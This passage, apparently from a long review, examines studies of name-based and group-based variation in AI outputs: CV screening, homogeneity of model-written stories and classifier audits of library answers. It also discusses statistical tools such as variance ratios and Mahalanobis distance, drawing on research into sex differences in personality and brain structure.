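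*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison, name changes within the same group, in a test of four older embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and an employer can use it to rank CVs by how closely their numbers match those of a job advertisement. The researchers changed the name on each top-ranked CV and checked whether it dropped off the shortlist. With a shortlist of five, nearly half dropped off when the new name suggested a different gender or race. Changing to another name from the same group had much the same effect.

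Other trivial changes mattered. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced the line breaks in a CV with spaces, Mistral's embedding model dropped it from the top five 73% of the time. The CVs in this test were often very similar, so a tiny change in score could move a CV several places. Still, an employer who used these shortlists would have been choosing candidates partly on formatting.

The similar overall rates do not rule out a group effect. Mistral's model dropped 63% of top-five CVs when a woman's name replaced a man's, but only 28% when a man's name replaced a woman's.

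A real average gap can also mislead about individuals. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male version had the higher average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%, but for a single CV the difference could go either way. (The versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in name and pronouns, so the name explains only part of the gap.)

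### Nearly a million summaries

In the tests so far, the model that made the decision also saw the name. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model summarizes a CV and another scores the summary. They found that scores change with the name but favor no group on average, which they call symmetric instability.

The researchers built 1,073 artificial CVs, matched them with real job advertisements, and gave each CV eight names that suggested different combinations of gender and race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). Four models wrote about 983,000 summaries: GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all old or small by the standards of December 2026. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The models had to leave out names and gendered pronouns, and almost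 always did.

On average, the summaries hardly differed. The largest gap between groups in average length was 0.71 tokens, less than one word, and the gaps in positive or negative tone were below 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger differences appeared in the tails. Nghiem and colleagues used software to rate how "agentic" the fourth sentence was, meaning how much it portrayed the applicant as taking the initiative. They generated every summary twice with different random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws, and called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between two summaries with the same name.

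By that definition, a new seed produces a large change 5% of the time. Averaged over the groups, a new name produced a large change more often than a new seed did, by 68% in Gemma, 47% in Llama and 33% in Qwen, but only 3% in GPT-4o-mini. The large changes went about equally in both directions. Between Asian men's and White women's names in Gemma, for example, 4.6% of pairs showed a large change one way and 5.0% the other.

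Some of these changes might make little difference to a human recruiter. In one pair, Llama credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and with "staff management" under another. The software rated the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 for agency and the second 0.90.

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the wording affected decisions by having GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants from 1 to 10 for job fit. The table shows the results with Gemma's summaries for 5,000 sets of eight names. The flip rate is the share of pairs of names in a set where one name scores at least 6 and the other scores lower than 6.

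| Model that scored | What it read | Average range across eight names | Sets with a range of 2 or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Original CV | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Original CV | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
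| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

The scores were least stable when the model read only the evaluative sentence. This is also the least realistic case, since an employer would normally have at least the whole summary. With full summaries, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was lower than with the original CVs, while Gemma's was higher. Averages still conceal some instability. In the tenth of sets where the fourth sentence varied most in agency, 15.2% of GPT-4o-mini's scores for the full summaries had a range of two points or more, compared with 7.2% for the same applicants' original CVs.

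The ranges overstate the effect of changing a name once. If scores were purely random and normally distributed, the range of eight scores would be, on average, about 2.5 times the range of two. The flip rates don't have this problem, because they average over pairs of names, but they include any changes that would have occurred if the same name had been run twice.

Nghiem and colleagues found a directional bias with CVs, in which Black and Hispanic women scored slightly higher and White men slightly lower. They conclude that scoring the fourth sentence alone removes this bias, but their results only partly support that. For Gemma's evaluative sentences, five of the six tests for differences between groups were significant, although the differences were tiny and smaller than those for CVs.

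The Kruskal–Wallis test they used is also poorly suited to the data. It treats the eight groups as separate sets of applicants, so differences between CVs obscure differences between names. When eight unrelated groups do not differ, the test statistic averages 7. For the full summaries, all 12 values were below 2, which suggests that the test could hardly have detected a small bias. A permutation test that shuffled the names within each set of eight would have been more sensitive.

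### Were the unstable cases unstable anyway?

Nghiem and colleagues also provide the best argument against blaming names for this instability. They counted a CV and job as unstable under name swaps if any two of the eight names produced a large change in the fourth sentence, and as unstable under a new seed if there was a large change between the two summaries for any one name. Depending on the model and the measure, 72–88% of the cases that were unstable under name swaps were also unstable under a new seed, compared with 18–21% of all cases. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that name swaps mostly amplify changes in cases that were already fragile.

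That leaves 12–28% of cases that seem to be unstable only when the name changes, but this share is partly inflated by the counting method. Eight names make 28 pairs, so each case had 28 chances to show a large change between names and only eight to show one between seeds. GPT-4o-mini has the largest share, 28% for agency, but the extra comparisons probably account for most of it, because a single name swap was barely more likely than a new seed to cause a large change in that model.

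Comparing single swaps avoids this problem. In Gemma, large changes were 68% more common after a name swap than after a change of seed, so about 40% of those that followed a name swap (0.68 / 1.68) exceed the number expected from a new seed. For GPT-4o-mini the figure is about 3%. Names therefore affected Gemma's wording but had very little effect on GPT-4o-mini's. These figures measure changes in wording, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the hiring flips would have happened without a name swap.

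It is less clear that race caused the effect in Gemma. Nghiem and colleagues point out that swaps between races produced more large changes than swaps between a man and a woman of the same race, while the length of the names made no difference. But they used one surname for each race, such as Washington for all Black applicants and Yang for all Asian ones, so swapping races changed the whole name, while swapping genders within a race changed only the first name. Gemma's output may have changed more because more of the text changed.

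### Is arbitrary treatment a wrong in itself?

Someone who loses a job interview through symmetric instability can complain that the same CV would have succeeded under another name, though not that the system disadvantages their group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* includes both comparative complaints, about how people fare relative to others, and non-comparative ones. It treats whether to call the latter "unfairness" or "injustice" as a matter of terminology, but whether the person has been wronged at all is a harder question.

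Nghiem and colleagues argue that symmetric instability violates counterfactual fairness, the principle that changing only a person's group should not change the decision. They also cite Creel and Hellman's *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) for the view that arbitrary treatment is harmful whether or not it favors a group. But Creel and Hellman mainly argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not wrong anyone, except in special circumstances.

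Creel and Hellman call a way of selecting people "arbitrary" when it serves the selector's own aims badly. An employer who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces will miss good workers. This is foolish, but they argue that it does not wrong the applicants, because the employer has no duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently.

One could object that employers should treat like cases alike. Creel and Hellman reply that whether people are alike depends on the purpose for which they are compared. If an algorithm for finding good widget makers selects Jane and passes over the equally skilled Joe, it works less well than it could. In their view, Joe is again complaining about inefficiency, and his complaint has no more moral force than before.

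Creel and Hellman accept that rejecting someone because of race wrongs that person, but not because the decision is arbitrary. Race can correlate with traits that an employer wants, so using it might even serve the employer's aims. So it matters why a decision changed. If it would also have changed with another name from the same group, or on a second run, it is arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. If the model favors men for engineering and women for nursing, it is deciding by gender even though its average gap is zero. By their reasoning, the 1,775 pairs that differed for GPT-5.4-mini could include both kinds of decision, and only further tests could separate them.

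Their argument is weaker where an employer has announced its criteria. People who spend time applying because they meet the listed requirements may have a claim to be judged on those requirements, and not on something unlisted such as their name. Creel and Hellman consider this possibility but doubt that such reliance is usually enough to bind an employer. They also make an exception for criminal justice, where people have other rights that make arbitrariness matter.

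Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many employers rely on one system, because the same error can then shut a person out of much of the job market. They report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated screening product. They consider this exclusion a moral problem whether or not it is arbitrary. An arbitrary system is harder to defend because it doesn't serve the employers' interests either.

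Suppose a qualified applicant has a 7% chance of an arbitrary rejection at each of ten employers. If these rejections are independent, the chance that all ten employers arbitrarily reject the applicant is about three in a trillion. If all ten use the same model, and it always gives the applicant's CV the same result, the chance is still 7%. Real cases fall between these extremes, because employers write different advertisements and prompts.

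For an employer who wants reliable scores, randomness is a defect and setting the temperature to 0 seems to be an improvement, although it makes bad decisions repeatable without making them better. Randomness gives applicants some protection, because a model that rejects a good CV at one company may accept it at the next. Creel and Hellman therefore propose adding some randomness to break up systematic exclusion.

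Most of the evidence so far suggests that symmetric instability is a reliability fault, with an unknown amount of discrimination mixed in. Seshadri and colleagues reach a similar view of their embedding models, though they stress that understanding the cause doesn't change the effect on applicants. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but not a model's consistent response to a particular name. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each CV twice under its own name and sending the unstable cases to a person, which requires no information about the applicant's group. An employer can also delete the name, as long as it does so before the first model processes the CV. In their experiment, the summaries contained almost no names, but the models that wrote them had been given the names.

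## Does a model's output vary more for some groups than for others?

Psychologists use the variance ratio to compare the spread of women's and men's scores, and it can also show whether a model's output varies more for some groups than for others. The output may vary too little, if the model describes the members of one group as more alike than the members of another, or too much, if its answers are less consistent when users write the way one group tends to write. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that whether uniform output is a problem depends on the task.

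### Stories about imaginary people

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for homogeneity bias, the tendency to describe members of some groups as more alike than members of others. In July 2023 they had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts were in 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories, with 500 for each combination of group and format.

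They then used BERT, an embedding model (also called an encoder), to turn each text into numbers that define an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how close two arrows are in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap with White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, while the gap between women and men was 0.037. If the similarities are normally distributed, a gap of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans 59% of the time. For women and men, the figure is 51%.

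In the most similar pair about African American men, both texts began "In a world divided by prejudice" and praised a man for defying stereotypes. Hardship was a more common theme in texts about the minority groups, but the racial gap also appeared among texts on other themes.

The evidence is not as strong as its precision suggests, because the analysis treated overlapping pairs as independent, as FiSCo's t-test did, and drew 12.97 million pairs from only 52,000 texts. It also assumed that race had the same effect in all 13 formats. The racial gaps did appear under all seven ways of encoding the texts. The gender gap was less stable, and among White and Asian Americans its direction depended on the encoder.

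### From similarity to a variance ratio

If every arrow has length 1, average similarity converts directly into a variance:

total variance = 1 − average cosine similarity

Identical texts have a similarity of 1 and therefore no variance. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, give average similarities for six models, all older or smaller than the strongest of December 2026. They don't calculate variance ratios, but their figures imply these:

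| Model | White-to-Black ratio | Men-to-women ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Chocolatine-Fusion-14B | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4 (compressed version) | 1.05 | 0.99 |

Five of the six models wrote more varied stories about White people than about Black people, and five wrote more varied stories about men than about women. The ratios are small, but they probably understate how much the variation differs between groups for any single prompt. The number of pairs implies that each group had 200 stories, one for each of 200 prompts, on subjects from power cuts to protests. These differences in subject add the same variance to every group, which brings the ratios closer to 1. If they account for half the variance in GPT-4.1's stories about White people, the White-to-Black ratio for the remaining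 variance is 1.09 instead of 1.04.

Total variance also sums variation across hundreds of dimensions, so it doesn't show how the stories differ. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that auditors should first decide which differences matter. In his example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the opening didn't specify the nurse's gender, the model usually made the nurse a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the couples were same-sex. A single similarity score would not show these patterns.

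### Does randomness explain it?

A model's stories about one group could be more alike because the model chooses words less randomly when writing about that group. Lee and Jeon tested this by measuring entropy, which is zero when one candidate for the next piece of text has all the probability and highest when all candidates are equally likely. They found no gender difference in entropy in any model, and only small, inconsistent racial differences. They conclude that sampling does not explain the bias.

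Their test is less direct than it seems, because entropy describes how many ways a model might continue one story, while the similarities compare stories written for different prompts. A model could have the same entropy for both groups and still repeat the same theme across its stories for one of them.

Changing the temperature is a more direct test. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, had GPT-4o mini write about computer-generated faces at five temperatures from 0 to 2. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at every temperature. Stories about Black people were more alike at the four lower temperatures and less alike at 2, where text may no longer be coherent. The gender gap was at least 0.26 standard deviations throughout, while the racial gap was as low as 0.05. In GPT-3.5, race had mattered far more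 than gender. The direction of the bias has therefore been more consistent than its size.

### A measure without an encoder

An encoder that learned from stereotyped text might itself place texts about some groups closer together. Agreement between encoders would not rule this out if they all learned from similar text. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, avoided the problem by asking for single words or short expressions. One prompt told GPT-4 that an American with a given name was playing a sport, and asked which. The researchers used 18 such activities, 15 names for each of eight groups, and 50 answers per name. They then calculated the probability that two random answers differ:

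P = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of each answer)

If a model answers "basketball" 60% of the time and "tennis" 40%, P is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48.

No group consistently received less varied answers. Averaged over the activities, P was 0.54 for Black names, 0.53 for Hispanic, 0.51 for White and 0.50 for Asian. When Lee and Lai replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts, only seven of 72 group differences (about 10%) replicated by their criterion, although they expected 83% to do so.

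That last result exaggerates how fragile the differences are. Lee and Lai resampled the names 1,000 times to estimate chance error, but their confidence intervals are too narrow, as if the 1,000 resamples were 1,000 subjects. Even an exact repeat of the study would probably have failed the same criterion in many cases. With a proper standard error, White and Black names differ significantly in four of the 18 activities (preparing food, commuting, being online and listening to music). In all four, answers varied more for the Black names, the opposite of homogeneity bias. On more open-ended prompts, however, answers consistently varied more for men's names than for women's.

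The measure has a weakness because it pools all the names in a group. If a model always gave the same dish to a given name, and a different dish to each of 15 names, the group would score 0.93 out of 1, even though the name alone would determine what each person ate.

Lee and Lai suggest that the bias in earlier studies may have come from the encoders. Their results fit that explanation, but comparing single words misses plot, tone and phrasing, which can be formulaic. A researcher could test the explanation by changing only the group labels in one set of stories and seeing whether the encoder's similarity scores change.

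### Flattened compared with whom?

A model can also make every group too uniform. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups, defined by race, gender, age and disability. In mid-2023 they told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models to answer as a member of each group, on subjects such as immigration and what life is like for that group in America. They collected 100 answers per group from each source.

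The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group, on nearly all four measures of diversity. Two of the measures, the average distance between texts and the total variance, are the same number if every arrow has length 1, so their agreement would add little evidence. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, the GPT models tended to use only three. For example, the models often described non-binary people as having their pronouns ignored, but left out that not all of them use "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature did not close the gap before the text became nonsense at 1.4.

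Newer work also finds too little variety in model output. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated survey answers kept only about 24% of the variance in human opinion. D K and Hatzel (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* that stories from ten models, especially frontier models, were more alike than stories written by people.

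Wang and colleagues argue that flattening does more harm to marginalized groups, because others have long portrayed them as one-dimensional. That argument is about harm, and doesn't establish that models lose more of the variety within those groups, which would require comparing each group's loss. Suppose the variance of a model's answers is 5 for group A and 4 for group B. If both groups of people have a variance of 10, the model has flattened B more. If the human variances are 10 and 8, it has halved both. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) measures how likely two members of a group are to answer differently, both among people and in the model, and compares the two. Lee and colleagues had no human baseline, so their results can't show whether the model stereotyped the groups or described them accurately.

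### Equal averages, unequal reliability

For users who want a correct answer, extra variety is usually a defect. Suppose a model's answers to two groups of users both average 70 points for quality and follow normal curves, but the variance is 100 for one group and 200 for the other. The standard deviations are then 10 and 14.1. The share of answers below an acceptable standard depends on where the standard lies:

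| Acceptable score | Falls short, variance 100 | Falls short, variance 200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.9% | 24.0% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 3.5 |
| 40 | 0.13% | 1.7% | 13 |

An audit that compared only averages would find no difference between these groups. Yet the second group's average would have to be 8.3 points higher for its answers to fall below 50 as rarely as the first group's. The imbalance would reverse if the standard were above the average. At a standard of 80, 84% of answers to the first group, whose scores vary less, would fall short, compared with 76% for the second.

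A variance ratio of 2 is easy to detect, since about 65 independent answers per group give an 80% chance of finding it. Finding out which users get the bad answers is harder. The 7.9% could mean that every user in the group occasionally gets a bad answer, or that a few users with an unusual way of writing nearly always do. Asking again would help only in the first case. An auditor needs several answers per user to tell the two cases apart.

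### "Prompt Fairness"

Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, propose two measures for cases where users ask the same question in different styles. One of them, sub-group sensitivity, is the conditional entropy H(answer | prompt, task, group). It is the entropy of the answers to each exact wording, averaged over the wordings typical of a group. For a yes-or-no question, it ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same answer to a given wording, to 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely for every wording.

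Despite its name, this measure does not capture sensitivity to wording. If a model always answers yes to half of a group's wordings and no to the other half, the sensitivity is 0, even though users who phrase the question differently can get opposite answers. If the model answers yes or no at random to every wording, the sensitivity is 1 bit, although the wording makes no difference. One way to isolate the effect of wording is to remove most of the randomness. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) did this by testing 11 models at temperature zero, with several wordings of each emergency and three runs of each wording.

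The second measure, cross-group consistency, is the distance between the distributions of answers that two groups receive, so a higher value means less consistency. Zhong and colleagues allow several definitions of distance, including total variation. For yes-or-no answers, total variation is the size of the gap between the two groups' averages. If the model answers yes for 70% of one group and 60% of the other, the distance is 0.10.

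They tested both measures on OpenThinker2-7B, a small model that had to predict from a few facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Another small model, Llama-2-13B, rewrote each question as if a White or Black man or woman had asked it:

| Style of the question | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 70% | 0.04 |
| White man | 70% | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 60% | 0.28 |
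| Black man | 75% | 0.09 |

Zhong and colleagues interpret the low accuracy and high sensitivity for Black women as bias, but no Black woman wrote any of these questions. In the published example, Llama's version opens with "Hey girl", contains the word "edumacation", and ends with an apology for being unable to fulfil the request. It also omits the facts about the person whose income the model has to predict, which the version in a White man's style includes. Poor rewriting could therefore cause much of the difference. The sample may also have been tiny. All four accuracies are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 questions per group. The gap between 60% and 75% would then be three answers.

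One proposed remedy is to ask the question in several ways and take the majority answer. This lowered the largest distance between groups from 0.16 to about 0.09. Voting makes answers more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. A majority of five is right 84% of the time if each answer has a 70% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

The other remedy, prompt neutralization, removes signs of the user's group before the model answers. On a different set of prompts, which asked for open-ended writing, it reduced the largest distance from 0.28 to 0.22. If every sign were removed, only chance differences should remain, so either the method missed many of the signs or most of the original 0.28 was noise.

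### Where unequal variation could come from

Lee and colleagues suggest that groups with more text written about them give a model more varied examples to learn from. They propose training two otherwise identical models, one on text balanced by race or gender. The same explanation could apply to names, since a common name appears in more contexts than a rare one.

Later training is a more plausible cause of the general loss of variety than the basic training objective, cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues blame for rewarding the likeliest text. A model minimizes cross-entropy by matching the frequencies in its data, so if 70% of women in the data give one answer, the best probability for that answer is 70%, not 100%. Rios-Sialer cites several studies in which models varied less after alignment training, which steers them towards safe and preferred answers. One of Wang and colleagues'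 small models had learned from data without moralizing answers and was still too uniform, so caution about sensitive topics can't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also test whether alignment training narrows the output for some groups more than others by calculating the variance ratio before and after it.

None of these causes involves how much the people themselves vary. GPT-4.1's men-to-women ratio of 1.06 happens to equal the boys-to-girls ratio that Giofrè and colleagues found for overall IQ, but it describes the wording of invented stories rather than children's test scores. A closer human parallel comes from research on *perceived* variability, which finds that people tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own. In some studies, members of lower-status groups also see their own group as the more uniform one. Lee notes another explanation from that research, that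 powerful people actually behave more variably because they are freer to ignore social norms. If so, a model that described them as more varied would be partly right, and measuring how much it exaggerated would require a comparison with people.

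## Can many small differences add up to a large one?

People can tell a man's face from a woman's in a photograph more than 95% of the time, although no single feature would let them do so. Del Giudice points out that the sexes differ in features such as mouth width and forehead height, mostly by a d below 1.00, and that the combination of features is what distinguishes the faces. Psychologists disagree about whether small differences in personality and the brain add up in the same way. The question also matters for AI systems, because a model's answers to women and men could differ slightly in many ways but not notably in any one.

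### Combining the differences

The Mahalanobis distance, D, extends d to several traits at once. Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012), in *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, explain it with two imaginary towns that are 3 miles apart from north to south, 3 miles apart from east to west, and 3,000 feet apart in altitude. The average of the three figures is 2.2 miles, but the towns are 4.3 miles apart. If traits are uncorrelated, their differences combine in the same way:

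D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Ten uncorrelated traits with a d of 0.2 each give D = √(10 × 0.04) = 0.63. For normal distributions, D converts to overlap in the same way as d, so the overlap is 75%, compared with 92% for one trait. An observer who knew all ten scores could guess a person's group correctly 62% of the time, compared with 54% from a single score.

The general formula allows for correlation:

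D = √(dᵀ R⁻¹ d)

Here **d** is the list of differences and R is the matrix of correlations between the traits within each group. The table below shows D for ten traits, each with a difference of 0.2, when every pair of traits has the same correlation.

| Correlation between traits | D if one group is higher on all ten | D if each group is higher on five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
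| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 2.00 |

If the traits are strongly and positively correlated, they largely repeat one another, so a group that is slightly higher on all ten has little more than one small difference. A group that is slightly higher on five and slightly lower on the other five stands out much more, because that profile is rare. A trait with no average difference can also raise D. If one trait has a d of 0.5, another has a d of zero, and their correlation is 0.6, D is 0.63, because the second trait explains some of the variation in the first that is unrelated to group.

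### A D of 2.71 for personality

Del Giudice and colleagues calculated D for 15 personality traits in a 1993 sample of 10,261 American adults. The average d for a single trait was 0.26, but D was 1.49, an overlap of 46%. Measurement error makes differences look smaller, so they corrected for it in two ways. Adjusting for the reliability of each scale raised D to 1.72. Using a statistical model to estimate the traits behind the answers, without measurement error, raised it to 2.71, an overlap of 18%. (The paper gives 10% because it measures overlap as a share of the two distributions' combined area.) They concluded that psychologists should reject the idea that men's and women's personality profiles differ only slightly.

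One of the 15 differences was large on its own. Women scored higher on sensitivity, which separates sentimental, tender-minded people from tough-minded ones, with a d of 1.34 in the raw scores and 2.29 in the error-free estimates. Without sensitivity, D falls from 2.71 to 1.71. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore argue that the other traits were the main source of the effect. But the differences add up as squares, and dropping sensitivity cuts D² from 7.3 to 2.9, a loss of 60%. Del Giudice's later chapter comes closer to this view and estimates that the traits contributed as unevenly as if 16% of them, two or three out of 15, had produced the whole effect. Still, modest differences can add up to a large one. The other 14 traits have an average d of only 0.31 in the error-free estimates, but together they give a D of 1.71.

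Correcting for measurement error is reasonable in a theory about traits, but an observer has only the raw scores. The corrected D of 2.71 would let an observer classify 91% of people correctly, while the raw scores' D of 1.49 allows 77%. *Statistical indices of masculinity-femininity* analyses a later online survey of about 21,600 Americans that measured the same 15 traits. The D in that survey is 1.17, which allows 72% to be classified correctly.

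Hyde, whose gender similarities hypothesis was the target, objected that D uses whichever combination of traits maximizes the difference between the groups. (*Controversy about average personality differences between men and women* (2012) quotes her reply.) Adding a trait therefore can never lower D, and in a small sample chance alone will raise it. If 50 women and 50 men take ten tests on which the sexes do not differ, D² will average 0.45. That corresponds to a D of 0.67, slightly more than ten real differences of 0.2 would produce. Del Giudice recommends at least 100 people per trait, or a formula that removes this upward bias. With 10,261 people and 15 traits the bias is negligible, so it can't explain the personality result.

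Critics also find D hard to interpret, since it measures distance along a line that mixes 15 traits. Del Giudice answers that a person's position on that line shows how typical of men or of women their whole profile is. He accepts that D is meaningful only for a coherent, theoretically justified set of traits. A single figure for the sex difference in personality therefore depends on which traits are included and how finely the questionnaire divides them.

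### Brains as mosaics

Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, used scans of more than 1,400 brains to study how features combine within one person. In their first sample, of 169 women and 112 men, they selected the ten brain regions whose volumes differed most between the sexes, with d between 0.70 and 0.84. They divided each region's range of volumes into three zones, with a "male end" containing the most extreme third of the men, a "female end" containing the most extreme third of the women, and a zone in between. They found that 35% of brains had at least one region at each end, while only 6% had all ten regions in the same zone. They concluded that most brains are mosaics and do not belong to two distinct classes.

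Whether most brains are mosaics depends on what counts as a mosaic. Between 23% and 53% of brains had features at both ends, depending on the data, and these brains were a majority in only one of seven analyses. Many of the other brains combined features from one end with features from the middle.

The standard for consistency is also very strict. If ten features were uncorrelated, a man would have about one chance in 59,000 of being at the male end on all of them. Del Giudice reports simulations in which few people were consistent even when every correlation was 0.9. In his example, a man who loves boxing and video games and hates talk shows and cosmetics doesn't count as consistent, because he is indifferent to golf. A rejoinder, *Response to Del Guidice et al online publication 2015* (2015), argues that the evidence comes from comparing how common the two patterns are, and that this comparison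 does detect distinct types in genitals and in the faces of different primate species. That shows the method can find two types when they are extremely distinct, but not that it would detect a weaker pattern.

Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, trained a program on the brain measurements of 1,166 young adults and had it guess the sex of 400 others. It was right 93% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% when they adjusted the measurements for head size, compared with about 58% for always guessing "female". Del Giudice cites a 2020 study in which a more careful adjustment for size reduced accuracy from over 80% to about 60%. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from men's brains being larger.

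Chekroud and colleagues wrote that the two results were "not mutually inconsistent", and simple arithmetic supports this. If the sexes differ by d = 0.8 on each of ten uncorrelated features, the combined difference, D, is 2.53, and a program that used all ten could identify a person's sex 90% of the time. But only 1.5% of people would have all ten features on their own sex's side of the midpoint, and someone's sex would correctly predict which side any one feature fell on only 66% of the time.

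Joel and colleagues themselves analysed a data set that shows both. It recorded how much 263 psychology students liked ten stereotyped activities, such as playing video games and watching talk shows. On average, the women were at the female end for 48% of the activities and at the male end for 8%, while the men were at the male end for 41% and at the female end for 11%. Counting each student's activities at each end separated the sexes almost completely. Yet 55% of the students had at least one activity at each end, and only 1.2% were consistent. A follow-up, *Analysis of Human Brain Structure Reveals that the Brain “Types” Typical of Males Are Also Typical of Females, and Vice Versa*, puts the mosaic claim more carefully. It accepts that brain structure predicts sex with about 80% accuracy, but argues that knowing two people's sex helps very little in predicting whether their brains are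 alike.

### Guessing the group from a model's output

An auditor can run the same kind of test on an AI system by training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to guess a user's group from the model's answer. The auditor trains it on some of the answers and tests it on the rest. With two groups of equal size, random guessing is right half the time, and any higher accuracy limits how much the two sets of answers can overlap:

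overlap ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

An accuracy of 60%, for example, means that the overlap is at most 80%, apart from sampling error. Accuracy does not set a minimum for the overlap, because a better classifier might detect a difference even when this one has an accuracy of 50% and detects none.

High classifier accuracy does not show harm either. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models answer emails to a university librarian. Each email stated whether the sender was an undergraduate, a professor, a former student or one of three other types of user. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best classifier identified the type from the reply 54% of the time, against 17% by chance. Across models, words such as "research", "thank" and "dear" helped to distinguish the types. The researchers read this as appropriate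 adaptation to the reader, which is plausible, since a professor may want a different answer than a first-year student would. But they did not measure whether all six types got equally useful help.

In *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) applied the method to sex and race in university and public libraries. They tested three small open models from 2024, all far behind the strongest models of December 2026. The simulated emails asked for things like the history of a sports team's name or help uploading a CV, and the sender's name suggested a sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups. Each model wrote 2,500 answers per setting, in five runs of 500.

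Three types of classifier then predicted the sender's sex from how often each answer used the 50 most frequent content words. The researchers removed titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", which would have revealed the sender's sex without showing any difference in service. They trained each classifier on four runs and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three classifiers.

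| Setting | Model | Sex (chance 50%) | Race or ethnicity (chance 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Llama-3.1 8B | 51.9–55.8% | 16.2–17.6% |
| University | Ministral 8B | 49.6–51.3% | 16.2–16.7% |
| University | Gemma-2 9B | 48.9–50.9% | 16.4–17.3% |
| Public | Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3–51.2% | 15.2–17.2% |
| Public | Ministral 8B | 48.4–51.6% | 18.0–19.8% |
| Public | Gemma-2 9B | 49.1–50.4% | 17.0–17.4% |

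Only two results were statistically significant, and both were sex differences in Llama's university answers. They came from a single word, "dear", which Llama used in 66.1% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men. Wang, Clark and Peña consider this a mild difference in style, and found no compelling evidence of a difference by race.

The figures for "dear" also show that the classifiers were weak. A rule that guessed "woman" whenever the word appeared, and "man" otherwise, would have been right 58.9% of the time, more often than any of the three classifiers. Because the classifiers failed to detect part of a difference that one word shows, their near-chance results for the other models are limited evidence that the answers were the same.

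The significance test was insensitive too, because it compared only five accuracies, one per run, with chance. For Ministral in public libraries, the best classifier guessed race correctly in about 494 of 2,500 answers, compared with the 417 expected by chance. If the guesses were independent, a surplus that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. The result was not significant in the published test, but it is worth rechecking, for instance with a permutation test that retrains the classifier after every shuffle.

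Even a perfect classifier of this type would detect only differences in word frequencies. Wang, Clark and Peña stress that two answers could use the same words equally often and still differ in accuracy or in the quality of the sources they recommend. They call the method a necessary first screen. All the emails were in standard English, so the audit can't show how the models would answer someone who writes in a dialect.

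### Differences that cancel out

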